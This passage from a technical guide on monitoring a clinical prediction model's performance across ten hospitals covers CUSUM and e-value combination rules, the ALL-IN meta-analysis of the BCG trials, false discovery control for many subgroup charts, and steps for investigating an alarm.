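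Mei proved that if every site changes at once, the delay approaches that of a CUSUM run on all the raw data as false alarms become rarer. For the ten hospitals, the formula gives 6.9 ÷ (10 × 0.105), or about seven cases each. This is far too optimistic for such a small network. If all the charts start at zero, each has a 71% chance of being above its limit after seven cases, so there is only a 3% chance that all ten are. The rule is also useless when one hospital declines alone, because there is no alarm until the nine healthy charts happen to be high together.

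The third option is to add up the ten CUSUMs and raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Each hospital sends its current value every round. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, show that with K independent sites and a limit of a, the average run length is at least

eᵃ ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴷ⁻¹/(K − 1)!).

For ten hospitals and 1,000 rounds, the limit is 22.7. The detection delay is approximately this limit divided by the combined evidence per round from the affected hospitals. It is 217 cases per hospital if performance declines at one hospital, 72 if it declines at three and 22 if it declines at all ten. Summing the evidence therefore detects the decline faster than the any-hospital rule once about three hospitals are affected.

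In practice the network should set these limits by simulation. For 100 sites and an average run length of 5,000, the formula gives a limit of about 139, but Liu and colleagues found that 89 was enough. They then simulated a rise of one standard deviation in the readings at some of the 100 sites. The table gives the average delay, in readings per site.

| Rule | 1 site affected | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
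| Any site | 23.3 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| Sum of all charts | 52.1 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the ten highest charts | 34.1 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Sum of each chart's excess over 4.6 | 25.2 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

The last two rules are compromises that filter out charts with little evidence, because the small random values from unaffected sites add noise to the sum. Counting only the excess over 4.6 adds about two readings to the delay when a single site changes, but is still twice as fast as the any-site rule when all sites change. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) also found that the best achievable delay depends on the fraction of sites affected, and that the plain sum of CUSUMs is slow when few sites are affected.

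Each hospital resets its own chart to zero before the coordinator adds the charts up. This matters because if the coordinator ran a single CUSUM on all the hospitals' results, healthy hospitals would pull it down by 0.09 per case, and it would rise only if at least five of the ten hospitals had declined.

A network that doesn't know whether to expect a decline at one hospital or at all of them can run both rules at once. To keep roughly the same rate of false alarms, the limits rise to 9.9 for any single chart and 23.7 for the sum. The delay increases only slightly, from 88 to about 95 cases for a decline at one hospital and from 22 to about 23 for a decline everywhere.

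Hospitals often install a software update on different dates, so performance may decline at one hospital after another. The any-hospital rule and the sum both allow for this, but Mei's result for the all-hospital rule assumes a simultaneous change. A fault that moves between hospitals is harder to detect. If several hospitals share a faulty mobile scanner, each hospital's chart may start to climb and then fall back when the scanner leaves. Xie and colleagues note that methods based on each site's CUSUM don't work for such changes. An alternative is to average the sites' likelihood ratios at each step and accumulate the averages in one chart, so evidence from successive hospitals adds up.

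### Multiplying and averaging e-values

Suppose each hospital instead tests whether its miss rate is above an agreed level and sends the coordinator its e-value, the stake it has built up by betting. The coordinator can multiply or average the ten e-values.

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals at 1.5 | 58 | 1.5 |
| One hospital at 100, nine at 0.7 | 4.0 | 10.6 |

Multiplying the hospitals' evidence is like betting the winnings from one hospital at the next. Weak evidence from many hospitals compounds quickly, but a few losing bets can wipe out a large win. Averaging is like splitting the initial stake into ten parts and betting each at a different hospital. Losses elsewhere can't wipe out a large win at one hospital, but small wins at all ten still average to a small win.

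With a limit of 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, only the product in the top row raises an alarm. The hospital with an e-value of 100 would have raised one by itself, but as one of ten hospitals it would need an e-value of about 200 to lift the average to 20. The any-hospital rule requires the same tenfold increase to account for ten chances of a false alarm.

The average of the hospitals' e-values is valid however their results depend on each other, as *E-values* (2019) emphasises. If each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when nothing is wrong, so does their average. The product is valid if the e-values are independent. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) shows that, in that case, no other valid way of combining them gives a larger result when all of them are at least 1. *Multiple testing under negative dependence*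 (2022) shows that some products remain valid when high values at one hospital make high values at others less likely.

Positive dependence is the real danger. Suppose that hospitals transfer patients to each other, and that two of them count the same patient. The model either misses this patient at both or detects the condition at both. With the usual bet, a miss doubles both stakes, which multiplies the product by 4, and a detected case multiplies it by 0.75² = 0.5625. At a miss rate of 20%, the expected multiplier is

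0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 1.25.

The expected value of the product should be 1 when nothing has gone wrong. After ten patients who are each counted at more than one hospital, it is over 9, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Assigning each patient to one hospital would solve this.

If the hospitals are independent, the coordinator can also split the stake equally between the product and the average. This gives 30 when ten hospitals are each at 1.5, which is enough for an alarm, and 7.3 when one is at 100 and the other nine are each at 0.7.

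### When the evidence keeps running

The coordinator can choose when to stop an e-process, but Choe and Ramdas (2024) show in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that the e-process may be valid only if that choice depends on its own history alone. In their example, a test for randomness averaged 1.39 on purely random data when they stopped it after five zeros in a row, a pattern visible in the raw data but not in the test's own history.

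In a hospital network, this could happen with the transferred patient if hospital B confirms the outcome a week before hospital A does. If B reports a miss, the coordinator knows that A's stake is about to double and can wait for it. If B reports a detected case, the coordinator can stop before A's stake falls. A's expected stake is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the guarantee fails even for the average. This can't happen if every bet is fair given everything the coordinator already knows, as it is when hospitals are independent.

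Otherwise, the coordinator can discount each e-process before averaging. One valid discount takes the square root of the highest value so far and subtracts 1, so a peak of 100 counts as 9. Choe and Ramdas proved that some discount of this kind is necessary for the method to work for every e-process.

A coordinator looking for a change at an unknown time needs e-detectors. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-detector as a running statistic that meets one condition when nothing has changed: whatever rule decides when to stop, its expected value at that point is at most the expected number of observations so far. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, but the product generally isn't. This explains why the sum of CUSUMs needs a high limit. A CUSUM is the logarithm of an e-detector, so adding ten CUSUMs multiplies ten e-detectors. The limit of 22.7 on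 the sum corresponds to a product of about 7 billion, whereas a limit of 1,000 is enough for one e-detector.

Averaging the ten e-detectors gives a slightly better version of the any-hospital rule. The average reaches 1,000 by the time any one hospital reaches 10,000, and sooner if several are high. Averaging doesn't assume independence, provided each hospital's bets are fair given the information the coordinator has. The only drawback is that hospitals have to send their current values, not just one signal.

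### Combining evidence instead of miss rates

Both methods can handle lasting differences between hospitals, because each hospital tests against its own baseline. Suppose hospital A has always missed 28% of patients and hospital B 12%, and each tests whether its rate has doubled. One month, A misses 28 of 100 patients and B misses 24 of 100. A's e-value is close to zero because its rate matches its baseline. B's is about 240, so the average is about 120, which is a clear alarm. The hospitals' combined miss rate of 26% would have been hard to interpret without knowing both histories.

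(The product in this case is 0.00003. A's results are so unlike a doubling that they cancel out all of B's evidence, so multiplication is a poor way to look for a decline at one hospital.)

The evidence per patient also differs, with a doubling from 28% providing about three times as much as a doubling from 12%. In the all-hospital rule, Banerjee and Veeravalli set each site's limit in proportion to the evidence expected from it per round after a change, so that the affected charts cross their limits at about the same time. A hospital with more patients per month would therefore need a higher limit.

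A random-effects average assumes that each hospital's true miss rate comes from a common distribution, and it estimates the mean of that distribution. Each hospital's weight is one divided by the sum of two variances, one for chance error at that hospital and one for real differences between hospitals. This is a sensible way to estimate how the model would perform at a typical or new hospital, but a poor way to find drift.

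Suppose true miss rates vary between the ten hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each monthly rate has a chance error of 4 points. The random-effects average then has a standard error of about 2 points. If one hospital's miss rate jumps from 20% to 40%, the average rises by 2 points, or one standard error, although the rise on that hospital's own chart is 5.0 standard deviations. The outlier also makes the hospitals look more different from each other, which widens the margin of error. Subtracting each hospital's average from last year removes the lasting differences between hospitals, but the rise in the combined average is still only 1.6 standard deviations, the same as in the network total.

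ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, make a related argument about clinical trials. They prefer to test the global null hypothesis, which is that a treatment has no effect in any trial. The random-effects alternative is that the average effect is zero, which would be true if the treatment helped in half the trials and did equal harm in the others. For a hospital network, "no change on average" would likewise be true if declines at some hospitals cancelled out improvements elsewhere, while "no decline anywhere" would be false.

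### ALL-IN meta-analysis and the BCG trials

Researchers have already combined running evidence from many sites in this way. ALL-IN (Anytime Live and Leading INterim) was first used in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers in several countries tested whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, also protected health workers from the coronavirus. Ter Schure and Grünwald describe one analysis of seven such trials and a separate one of four trials in elderly people. The steering committee kept the two groups apart because it expected the vaccine to act differently on older immune systems. If the e-values from both groups had been multiplied together, harm in one group could have cancelled out evidence of benefit in the other.

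Each trial's individual participant data was uploaded to a secure site under a data transfer agreement, so this was not a federated analysis, although the method can also work with summaries. Each trial's e-value came from betting, at every infection, that the vaccine reduced the risk by 20%, the smallest benefit of interest. Multiplying the trials' e-values gave the combined e-value. A trial with no infections yet had an e-value of 1, which left the product unchanged.

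A dashboard showed the e-values for each day with an infection on a logarithmic scale, with a dotted line marking the threshold of 400. This was much higher than the usual 20 because the researchers had divided their 5% allowance for false conclusions. They gave a tenth of it to infections and the rest to hospital admissions, then split each share equally between benefit and harm. Infections therefore got 0.25% in each direction, which made the threshold 1 ÷ 0.0025 = 400.

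The people who uploaded the data could see the combined e-value and their own trial's contribution to it, and they later agreed to show each other their trials' contributions. Seeing these results encouraged them to keep their data up to date and check for errors. The committee that decided which trials to include did not see results until the first trials had finished and the analysis was almost complete.

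ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, report that by the end of 2020 the analysis could conclude that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit. No trial had finished by then. The evidence came from two that were still under way, in South Africa, which had an unforeseen wave of infections in June and July, and in the Netherlands, where infections surged after the summer. Nobody could have planned the timing of an analysis around these waves, so it was useful to have a method that needs no schedule or maximum sample size. Five of the seven trials later in the combined analysis stopped recruiting early, perhaps because the vaccine looked disappointing, and this doesn't affect the method's guarantee either.

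This makes the confidence interval wider, about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of two. Across the seven trials, the infection rate in the vaccinated group was 0.98 times the rate in the comparison group, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.27. A conventional interval would run from about 0.83 to 1.16. The wider interval includes 0.8, a 20% reduction, which the project had chosen as its smallest benefit of interest. By that standard, even the seven trials together did not rule out a worthwhile benefit, so the 2020 conclusion seems too strong unless the investigators had a larger effect in mind.

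ter Schure and colleagues acknowledge that the extra width is a waste when nobody will update the analysis. Their example is a set of five trials of an mpox drug that started independently under a common protocol, with no more trials likely. Hospitals that monitor a model for years are in the opposite position.

However, a network needs to adapt the BCG analysis. That analysis tested one claim from the first day, but a model may fail after working well for two years, so the network needs e-detectors. The BCG researchers also expected any benefit to be similar in every trial, which favours multiplication. A model may fail at only one hospital, so the network needs to average the e-detectors as well as, or instead of, multiplying them.

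### Late, missing and linked hospitals

When a hospital reports late, the coordinator can keep using its last e-value, just as the BCG dashboard kept the e-value at 1 for trials without infections. The alarm remains valid as long as the coordinator includes every result that has arrived, whether it strengthens or weakens the evidence. Late reports are a much bigger problem under the all-hospital rule, because a single one can delay the alarm for every hospital.

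If a hospital leaves the network, the coordinator should also freeze its last e-value rather than delete it. Suppose nine hospitals each have an e-value of 1.5 and the tenth has 0.1 when it drops out. The product is 3.8 with the tenth hospital and 38 without it, so deleting one hospital's unremarkable results would set off an alarm. A hospital that joins later can start at 1 without changing the product, but a coordinator that averages e-values has to reserve a share of the initial stake for newcomers.

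Under some rules, a site's silence means that it has little evidence of drift. Liu and colleagues, for example, let sites report only when their charts are above a small limit. With a limit of 0.5, at most 61% of healthy sites transmit at any moment, and detection delays are almost the same as with full reporting. In a hospital network, though, silence may also mean that the monitoring program has crashed, so each hospital should regularly signal that its chart is still running, even if it has nothing else to report.

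A hospital may also send a wrong figure. Xie and colleagues describe rules that wait until at least two charts cross their limits, so that one corrupted site can't set off an alarm by itself. But a decline may well begin at a single hospital, and these rules would miss it until a second hospital's chart crossed its limits. It makes more sense to require two charts only for decisions that affect every hospital, such as switching the model off across the network, and to let a single chart trigger a check at the hospital concerned.

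Correlation between hospitals is the most serious problem because most of the guarantees assume independence. Under the all-hospital rule, for example, if a shared cause made all ten charts move in step, they could all be above the limit of 0.69 up to half the time, instead of at most 1/1,024 of the time. Hadjiliadis and colleagues left correlated sites as a harder problem for later work.

A software update installed at all ten hospitals is one such cause. If the update makes the model worse, the charts rise together and the alarm is correct. But if it only changes how hospitals record outcomes, so that more patients count as missed, every e-value grows even though the model is no worse. Averaging doesn't help, because it protects against dependence between valid e-values, and these are all invalid in the same way. Hospitals can reduce the risk by installing updates on different dates, so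 that those still on the old version serve as a comparison.

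## Finding which site or subgroup has declined

After a general alarm, the coordinator knows only that the model has probably got worse somewhere. Finding out where usually takes more data than raising the alarm did. For example, if ten hospitals each have an e-value of 1.5, the product is about 58, which is enough for an alarm, but no single hospital's result is strong enough to justify an investigation there.

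Results from all the hospitals can be combined as evidence that something in the network has changed, but it is harder to show that hospital C has changed. If the hospitals are independent, results from the other nine don't depend on whether C has declined, so only C's own patients provide evidence. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) uses this argument to prove a lower limit on the detection delay. The paper also reports a simulation with 50 data streams, each a series of results that feeds one chart. When 25 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, a sum of CUSUMs raised a general alarm after an average of 8 observations per stream, while a method that identifies individual streams took 27 to identify its first. When only five streams changed, the general alarm took 37 observations per stream and the first identification took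 44.

### Fifty charts at once

The finest breakdown in the imaginary network has 50 charts, one for each of the five subgroups at each of the ten hospitals. Suppose each chart has an average run length of 1,000 cases and receives 10 cases a month. A single chart would then raise a false alarm about every 100 months, but the network may see one about every two months across all 50 charts. Each time, a hospital would search for a fault that doesn't exist.

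To restore a rate of one false alarm every 100 months for the whole network, each chart needs an average run length of 50,000 cases. Raising the limit from ln 1,000 = 6.9 to ln 50,000 = 10.8 guarantees this, but it increases the detection delay from about 66 cases to about 103, or over ten months. By then the model has missed about 21 patients it would have flagged before the decline, compared with 13 at the lower limit.

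These limits are cautious, as they were for a single chart. If the network sets them by simulation, a limit of about 8.1 should be enough. The delay is then about 78 cases, which is still nearly eight months.

### Error over patience

The false discovery rate is the usual measure of how far the coordinator can trust a list of streams flagged as changed. It is the expected share of those streams that have not changed, and researchers who run many tests at once often keep it below 5%. A long average time between false alarms does not guarantee a low false discovery rate.

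Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that any procedure with a finite average run length, including an ordinary control chart, has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if nothing has changed at any site, a finite average run length means that the procedure will eventually flag a stream. If the coordinator reports at that moment, every stream in the report is a false discovery. Using a slower chart doesn't help, because it only delays the false alarm, and a report made after 10,000 observations would still be entirely wrong.

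Some methods keep the false discovery rate at 5% only if the coordinator chooses the date of the check without using the data. In a simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 100 unchanged streams, one such method had a false discovery rate of about 5% after 100, 200 and 400 observations. When they instead stopped at the method's first alarm, 91% of runs produced a false report within 400 observations.

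They propose a different measure, error over patience:

error over patience = false discovery rate when monitoring stops ÷ expected monitoring time.

The measure takes the worst case over all stopping rules and all patterns of change. If this worst case is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected monitoring time. Suppose the coordinator will report within two years and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. Each of the 50 charts receives 240 cases in that time, so α has to be 0.05 ÷ 240, or about 0.0002.

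Under this measure, the permitted error grows with time, which is necessary for the chart to stay sensitive for years. The measure also covers only one report. A hospital network will keep monitoring after its first alarm, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that a guarantee for a series of decisions would have to account for the errors that build up.

### Letting several declines lower the bar

Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple tests, to e-detectors. Each stream has its own e-detector, such as a CUSUM before taking the logarithm. The coordinator sorts the K values from highest to lowest and compares the value at rank r with a bar of

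K ÷ (α × r).

The coordinator then finds the lowest-ranked stream that meets its threshold, and flags that stream and every stream ranked above it. The following invented example uses five network-wide subgroup charts and α = 0.001.

| Rank | Subgroup | E-detector | Bar | Reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kidney disease | 4,000 | 5,000 | No |
| 2 | Aged over 80 | 2,700 | 2,500 | Yes |
| 3 | Diabetes | 1,900 | 1,667 | Yes |
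| 4 | Heart failure | 300 | 1,250 | No |
| 5 | Aged under 40 | 2 | 1,000 | No |

The lowest-ranked subgroup to reach its threshold is at rank 3, so the coordinator names the top three, including kidney disease, which did not reach its own threshold. If every subgroup had to reach 5,000, the coordinator would name none of them. The threshold can be lower further down the ranking because one wrong name among three makes only a third of the report wrong.

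This also means that an unchanged subgroup can be listed because other subgroups have declined. With α = 0.001, the guaranteed average wait before an unchanged subgroup is first listed is 1,000 observations if nothing changes, but only 333 if two subgroups have declined. When listing a subgroup has serious consequences, such as switching the model off for those patients, it makes more sense to use the same strict threshold for every subgroup, which limits the expected number of wrongly listed subgroups instead of their share of the list.

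Subgroups at one hospital overlap, since the same patient may be over 80 and have kidney disease. The method allows this, but each e-detector must be valid given everything the coordinator knows from the other charts. The hospital should therefore enter the patient's outcome in both charts at the same time.

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) develops a related method that lets streams join and leave. It divides each e-detector by the time since monitoring began and keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen level on any date fixed in advance. This would suit a network that publishes a report every quarter. However, the e-detector value needed to flag a subgroup rises over time. With 50 subgroups and a 5% rate, it is 30,000 ÷ r after three months and 600,000 ÷ r after five years, so a late decline needs much more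 evidence than an early one.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 100 independent streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation. They aimed for an error of at most 5% over 400 observations.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Observations to name 80% of 10 changed streams | Observations to name 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
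| Same high bar for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| Separate charts, no correction for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |

The last row shows the results for a network where every hospital runs sensible charts but nobody adjusts for the number of charts. The more streams change, the more time e-d-BH saves compared with using the same high threshold for every stream. This is expected, because its threshold falls with each stream it flags.

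The first report from e-d-BH was much less complete. When 50 streams had changed, it came about 29 observations after the change and included only two of the 50 on average. A coordinator who treated that list as final would have missed the other 48.

The delays also look shorter than they would be in a hospital. An observation in this simulation provides about as much evidence as one patient with the condition in the imaginary network (0.125 compared with 0.105), so 77 observations correspond to roughly 92 patients. A subgroup with 10 cases a month would take about nine months to reach that number. Another of their simulations used count data, with average counts ten times lower in half the streams than in the rest. Many changes in the low-count streams were still undetected after 100 observations, and rare subgroups would have the same problem.

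### A chart of the worst subgroup

A network can also follow many subgroups on a single chart. In the readmission simulations, Feng and colleagues included a chart that tracks whichever preset subgroup currently looks worst. Suppose the model's positive predictive value should be at least 40% in every subgroup. For each flagged patient, the subgroup's running total rises by 0.4 if the prediction was wrong and falls by 0.6 if it was right, so the total has no trend when the value is exactly 40%. The chart calculates this total from every possible starting date, scales it by that subgroup's normal amount of noise, and plots the highest result. It handles unflagged patients similarly, and weights patients to allow for the effect of treatment.

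This chart can detect a decline faster than a chart of the average when only one of the preset subgroups is affected. The average tends to be faster when everyone is affected, because it uses all the patients and needs no correction for the number of subgroups. Neither was consistently faster across 12 simulated scenarios. The simulations tracked only three groups: all patients, a subgroup with 40% of them, and the remaining 60%, so they offer little guidance on subgroups with a tenth of one hospital's patients.

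Feng and colleagues list three drawbacks. The most serious is that the chart's power depends on how well the preset subgroup overlaps with the patients actually affected. In the miss-rate CUSUM, if the miss rate doubles for only three quarters of a hospital's kidney patients, the rate for the whole subgroup rises to 35% instead of 40%, and the delay at the limit for 50 charts grows from 103 cases to about 195. If it doubles for half of them, the subgroup's rate is 30% and the chart barely climbs.

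The hospital also needs more data before it starts, because each subgroup must have its own required level. Feng and colleagues warn that collecting these data could delay a model's launch. The alarm limit must also allow for the number of subgroups and for repeated checks.

An alarm on this chart supports the claim that some subgroup has fallen below its required level. The subgroup with the highest total is the obvious one to check first, but the chart's false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover the claim that this particular subgroup has fallen below its level.

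### Subgroups in breast cancer detection

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* describes a model trained on mammograms from Emory University. The dataset had 217,672 images from 20,128 people, and an image counted as positive if radiologists had scored it as suspicious or worse. The model detected 68% of positive cases overall. Its sensitivity for white patients as a whole was unremarkable, but for those aged 80 or over it was only 51%. Separate charts for each ethnic group and each age band would not have isolated that combination.

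To test a CUSUM chart, the researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 images at random with replacement. The first 100 batches had roughly the usual mix of patients. In the other 100, they raised the share of one weak subgroup by 30 percentage points. For patients aged 80 or over, the share rose from about 5% of images to 35%. The chart tracked the sensitivity of each whole batch.

| Subgroup added | False alarms | Delay in batches |
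|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 1 | 1 |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 |

The experiment shows that a CUSUM can detect a fall in overall performance when the patient mix changes, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that it can quickly identify performance drift in underperforming subgroups. The model's performance within each group was the same after batch 100 as before, and the overall figure fell only because more patients came from a group on which it had always performed poorly. A chart of whole batches also can't show which group is responsible. The change in mix was far larger than most hospitals would see, and the dataset had only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the same few images appeared repeatedly.

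Patients aged 80 or over supplied only about 6% of the positive images, so a chart of whole batches would heavily dilute a real decline in performance among them.

### Preset subgroups or a search

Monitoring preset subgroups can miss a decline if the affected group isn't on the list. Hospitals tend to think first of age, sex and ethnicity, but *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends also including technical groups, such as the maker of the scanner, the type of ECG device and the quality of the image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a real case in which a change in the type of machine doubled the recall rate, the share of women whom the screening service would ask to return for more tests. A breakdown by age would probably have shown a rise in every age band without revealing the cause.

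The alternative is to search for the worst subgroup. Ha uses Bayesian optimisation, which checks a few subgroups, uses the results to predict which of the others is likely to be worst, checks that one and repeats. On census records and bicycle rentals, the method found the worst subgroup after roughly 50 to 100 checks, far fewer than other methods needed.

However, each check requires labels. If each check uses 50 confirmed cases, 50 to 100 checks would need 2,500 to 5,000, which would take two to four years to collect at a hospital with 100 a month. For the 80 combinations of age, sex, ethnicity and kidney disease considered earlier, the search might need as many cases as checking every combination. It also finds the subgroup with the worst performance now, which may have been just as bad from the start.

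Searching also turns up chance findings. Suppose a hospital has 10 cases in each of those 80 combinations, and the model's true miss rate is 20% in all of them. There is a 40% chance that the model will miss at least six of the 10 cases in at least one combination. Anyone who saw only that result would think the miss rate had tripled.

A hospital can guard against this by searching for subgroups in one half of its data and testing in the other. SHIFT, a method introduced by Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, works this way. The user first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth finding. SHIFT then uses half the records to learn which patients seem to have larger errors than before, and tests that one group on the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the group, searching many subgroups doesn't raise the false-alarm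 rate.

Singh and colleagues simulated 8,000 patients before a change and 8,000 after it. When the link between inputs and outcome changed in one subgroup, SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of simulated datasets, and the better of two rival methods did so in 26%. When the mix of patients changed instead, the figures were 94% and 46%. But in that second case SHIFT identified the affected subgroup with an accuracy of only 42%, so detecting that a subgroup was affected was again much easier than identifying its patients.

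SHIFT was also applied to a readmission model that had moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently, as the likely reason. A single hospital could compare two periods in the same way without sharing any records. At 2,000 admissions a month, collecting 8,000 patients would take four months if the hospital measured accuracy, but more than six years if it measured misses among patients with the condition. If it repeated the test every month, it would also need to correct for repeated looks at the data.

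*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its method, DriftInspector, searches for relevant subgroups during model training and then monitors them after deployment. DriftInspector detected severe drifts in small subgroups that detectors of overall drift had missed. This is practical for a hospital network because the developer can send every site the same list of subgroups.

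Fixing the list of subgroups in advance doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) checked 158 preset subgroups of intensive care patients to see where two models differed in how well they predicted death. It compared models rather than measuring drift, but the statistical task was similar. Even with about 50,000 admissions in the test data, only one subgroup, all patients with a heart diagnosis, had both a clear difference and enough patients to support it. The highest-scoring subgroup, heart patients aged 80 or over, had too few patients. In simulations, the procedure also flagged very small subgroups too often.

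A sensible approach is to set alarms for a short, preset list of subgroups and to search once or twice a year for others to add. Any decline the search finds should be confirmed in new patients before the subgroup is added.

### When privacy hides the subgroups that matter

Rules that hide small counts to protect patients have the greatest effect on the subgroups that most need monitoring. For example, if the network hides counts from 1 to 10, it can't detect a rise from 4 to 8 misses in one hospital's subgroup because both counts are hidden.

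When a subgroup declines at every hospital, the best way to detect it sooner is to add up the subgroup's results across hospitals before applying the rule. Five network-wide charts, each with 100 cases a month, need the same limit as the 50 small charts to give one false alarm every 100 months, because there are a tenth as many charts and each collects cases ten times as fast. The delay is still about 103 cases, but they arrive in about one month instead of ten. Adding up the results doesn't help with a decline at only one hospital.

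To detect a decline in a subgroup such as kidney patients, a hospital can report over a longer window. In six months it has about 60 kidney patients and 12 misses, and a doubling to 24 is a rise of 3.9 standard deviations. The coordinator would still see some blanks, because the count is 10 or lower in about a third of normal windows. A decline that begins halfway through a window raises the count only to 18, or 1.9 standard deviations. If the hospital published a new six-month total every month, anyone could subtract one total from the next and learn how the newest month differs from the one that dropped out. Windows that don't overlap are safer, but they take longer to reveal a decline.

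The network can also group similar hospitals. If three hospitals use the same laboratory system, combining their kidney patients gives 30 cases a month. This works well for detecting a fault in the shared system. But if the miss rate doubles at only one hospital, the combined rate is 27%, which is too low for a CUSUM designed to detect 40%, because it climbs only above 29%. The network should choose the groups in advance, for a reason such as shared equipment, since grouping hospitals by how bad their latest results look would be another kind of search.

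Shrinkage pulls each hospital's estimate toward the average for the whole network. With the weights used earlier for baselines, a hospital that missed 24 of 60 kidney patients would get an estimate of 30% instead of 40%. Adu Bonsu uses shrinkage as a secondary analysis to stabilize the estimates for small subgroups. It helps decide which subgroup to examine first, but an alarm based on the shrunken estimate would be slow to react to a real decline at one hospital.

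Charts that each hospital runs on its own small counts can still contribute to e-d-BH. With α = 0.001, the threshold never falls below 1,000, however many streams the coordinator flags, so a hospital can withhold every e-detector value below 1,000 without changing the result. A CUSUM of this kind needs at least ten misses to reach 1,000, and usually more than 20. Hospitals should send the values monthly and round them down, because a value that doubled overnight would reveal that the model had just missed someone. Rounding down can slightly delay flagging a stream, but it can't cause a stream to be flagged falsely.

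## Investigating an alarm and choosing a response

Once the coordinator knows where misses have risen, someone has to find out why. The model may have got worse, but a broken laboratory connection or a change in how staff record sepsis could also raise the count.

It makes sense to begin with quick checks whose failure would make the later ones meaningless. Drug-safety networks do this too. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes the steps that Mini-Sentinel, the pilot for the FDA's Sentinel System, set for a positive signal. Investigators review the validity of the data and the program code before running further analyses. *Active Safety Surveillance Using Real‐World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation* likewise puts checks of the database first and the definition of the outcome second. The following order is sensible for a predictive model.

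| Check | What summaries can show | What someone at the hospital has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feed and software version | Missing values, units, age of inputs, version numbers | Why a value changed or stopped arriving |
| 2. Outcome definition and labels | Number of cases, exclusions and outstanding labels | Whether the "missed" patients really had the condition |
| 3. Case mix | Age, severity and route of admission | Traits that nobody records as a code |
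| 4. Clinicians' behaviour | Tests ordered, alerts answered, treatment at each level of risk | Why staff changed what they do |
| 5. The model | AUC, and calibration in each band of risk | What the missed patients have in common |

### Working through the checks

The evidence for checking the data feed first comes partly from *Validation is not enough*, which followed four models in one large healthcare organisation. Changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly and consistently associated with declining performance than changes in the patients were. The sample is small and an association doesn't prove a cause, but checks on the data feed also take the least effort. The coordinator can also test each hospital's live model with the file of invented patients used to check the evaluation program. If a score differs from the one at launch, the software or its settings have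 changed.

The age of an input can matter as much as its value. BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern, warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded its predictions and the time since each patient's latest blood lactate test. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the lactate result was less than two hours old but 0.01 if more than 22 hours old. If a ward began to test less often, BEACON would probably miss more patients, even if its software and the severity of patients' illness stayed the same. Its developers had underestimated this effect because their earlier tests left out time points with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements.

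Next, the hospital checks that it still counts cases the same way and that the recent labels are complete. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers checked the source data first, then performance, then calibration, and finally clinical decisions. Mislabelling had made the apparent frequency of the conditions vary from year to year, which limited the years they could use. Calibration later shifted for delirium and sepsis, whose labels came from discharge codes, but not for kidney injury, whose labels came from standard clinical criteria. A change in coding would explain this pattern, but kidney injury was also many times more common than the other two conditions, so the labels may not be the reason for the difference.

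Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that case mix alone doesn't explain an alarm. Suppose a model misses 10% of straightforward cases and 30% of difficult ones, and a hospital's patients with the condition are split evenly between the two. The overall miss rate is 20%. If difficult cases grew to 90% of the total, the miss rate would be 28%. No mixture could take it above 30%, so a rise to 40% must have another cause.

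Clinicians' behaviour affects both the model's inputs and its labels. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues note that staff may have been reacting to the patient rather than the alarm. Either way, a hospital that tests flagged patients more often will find more disease among them, so a change in how staff respond to alarms can change measured performance.

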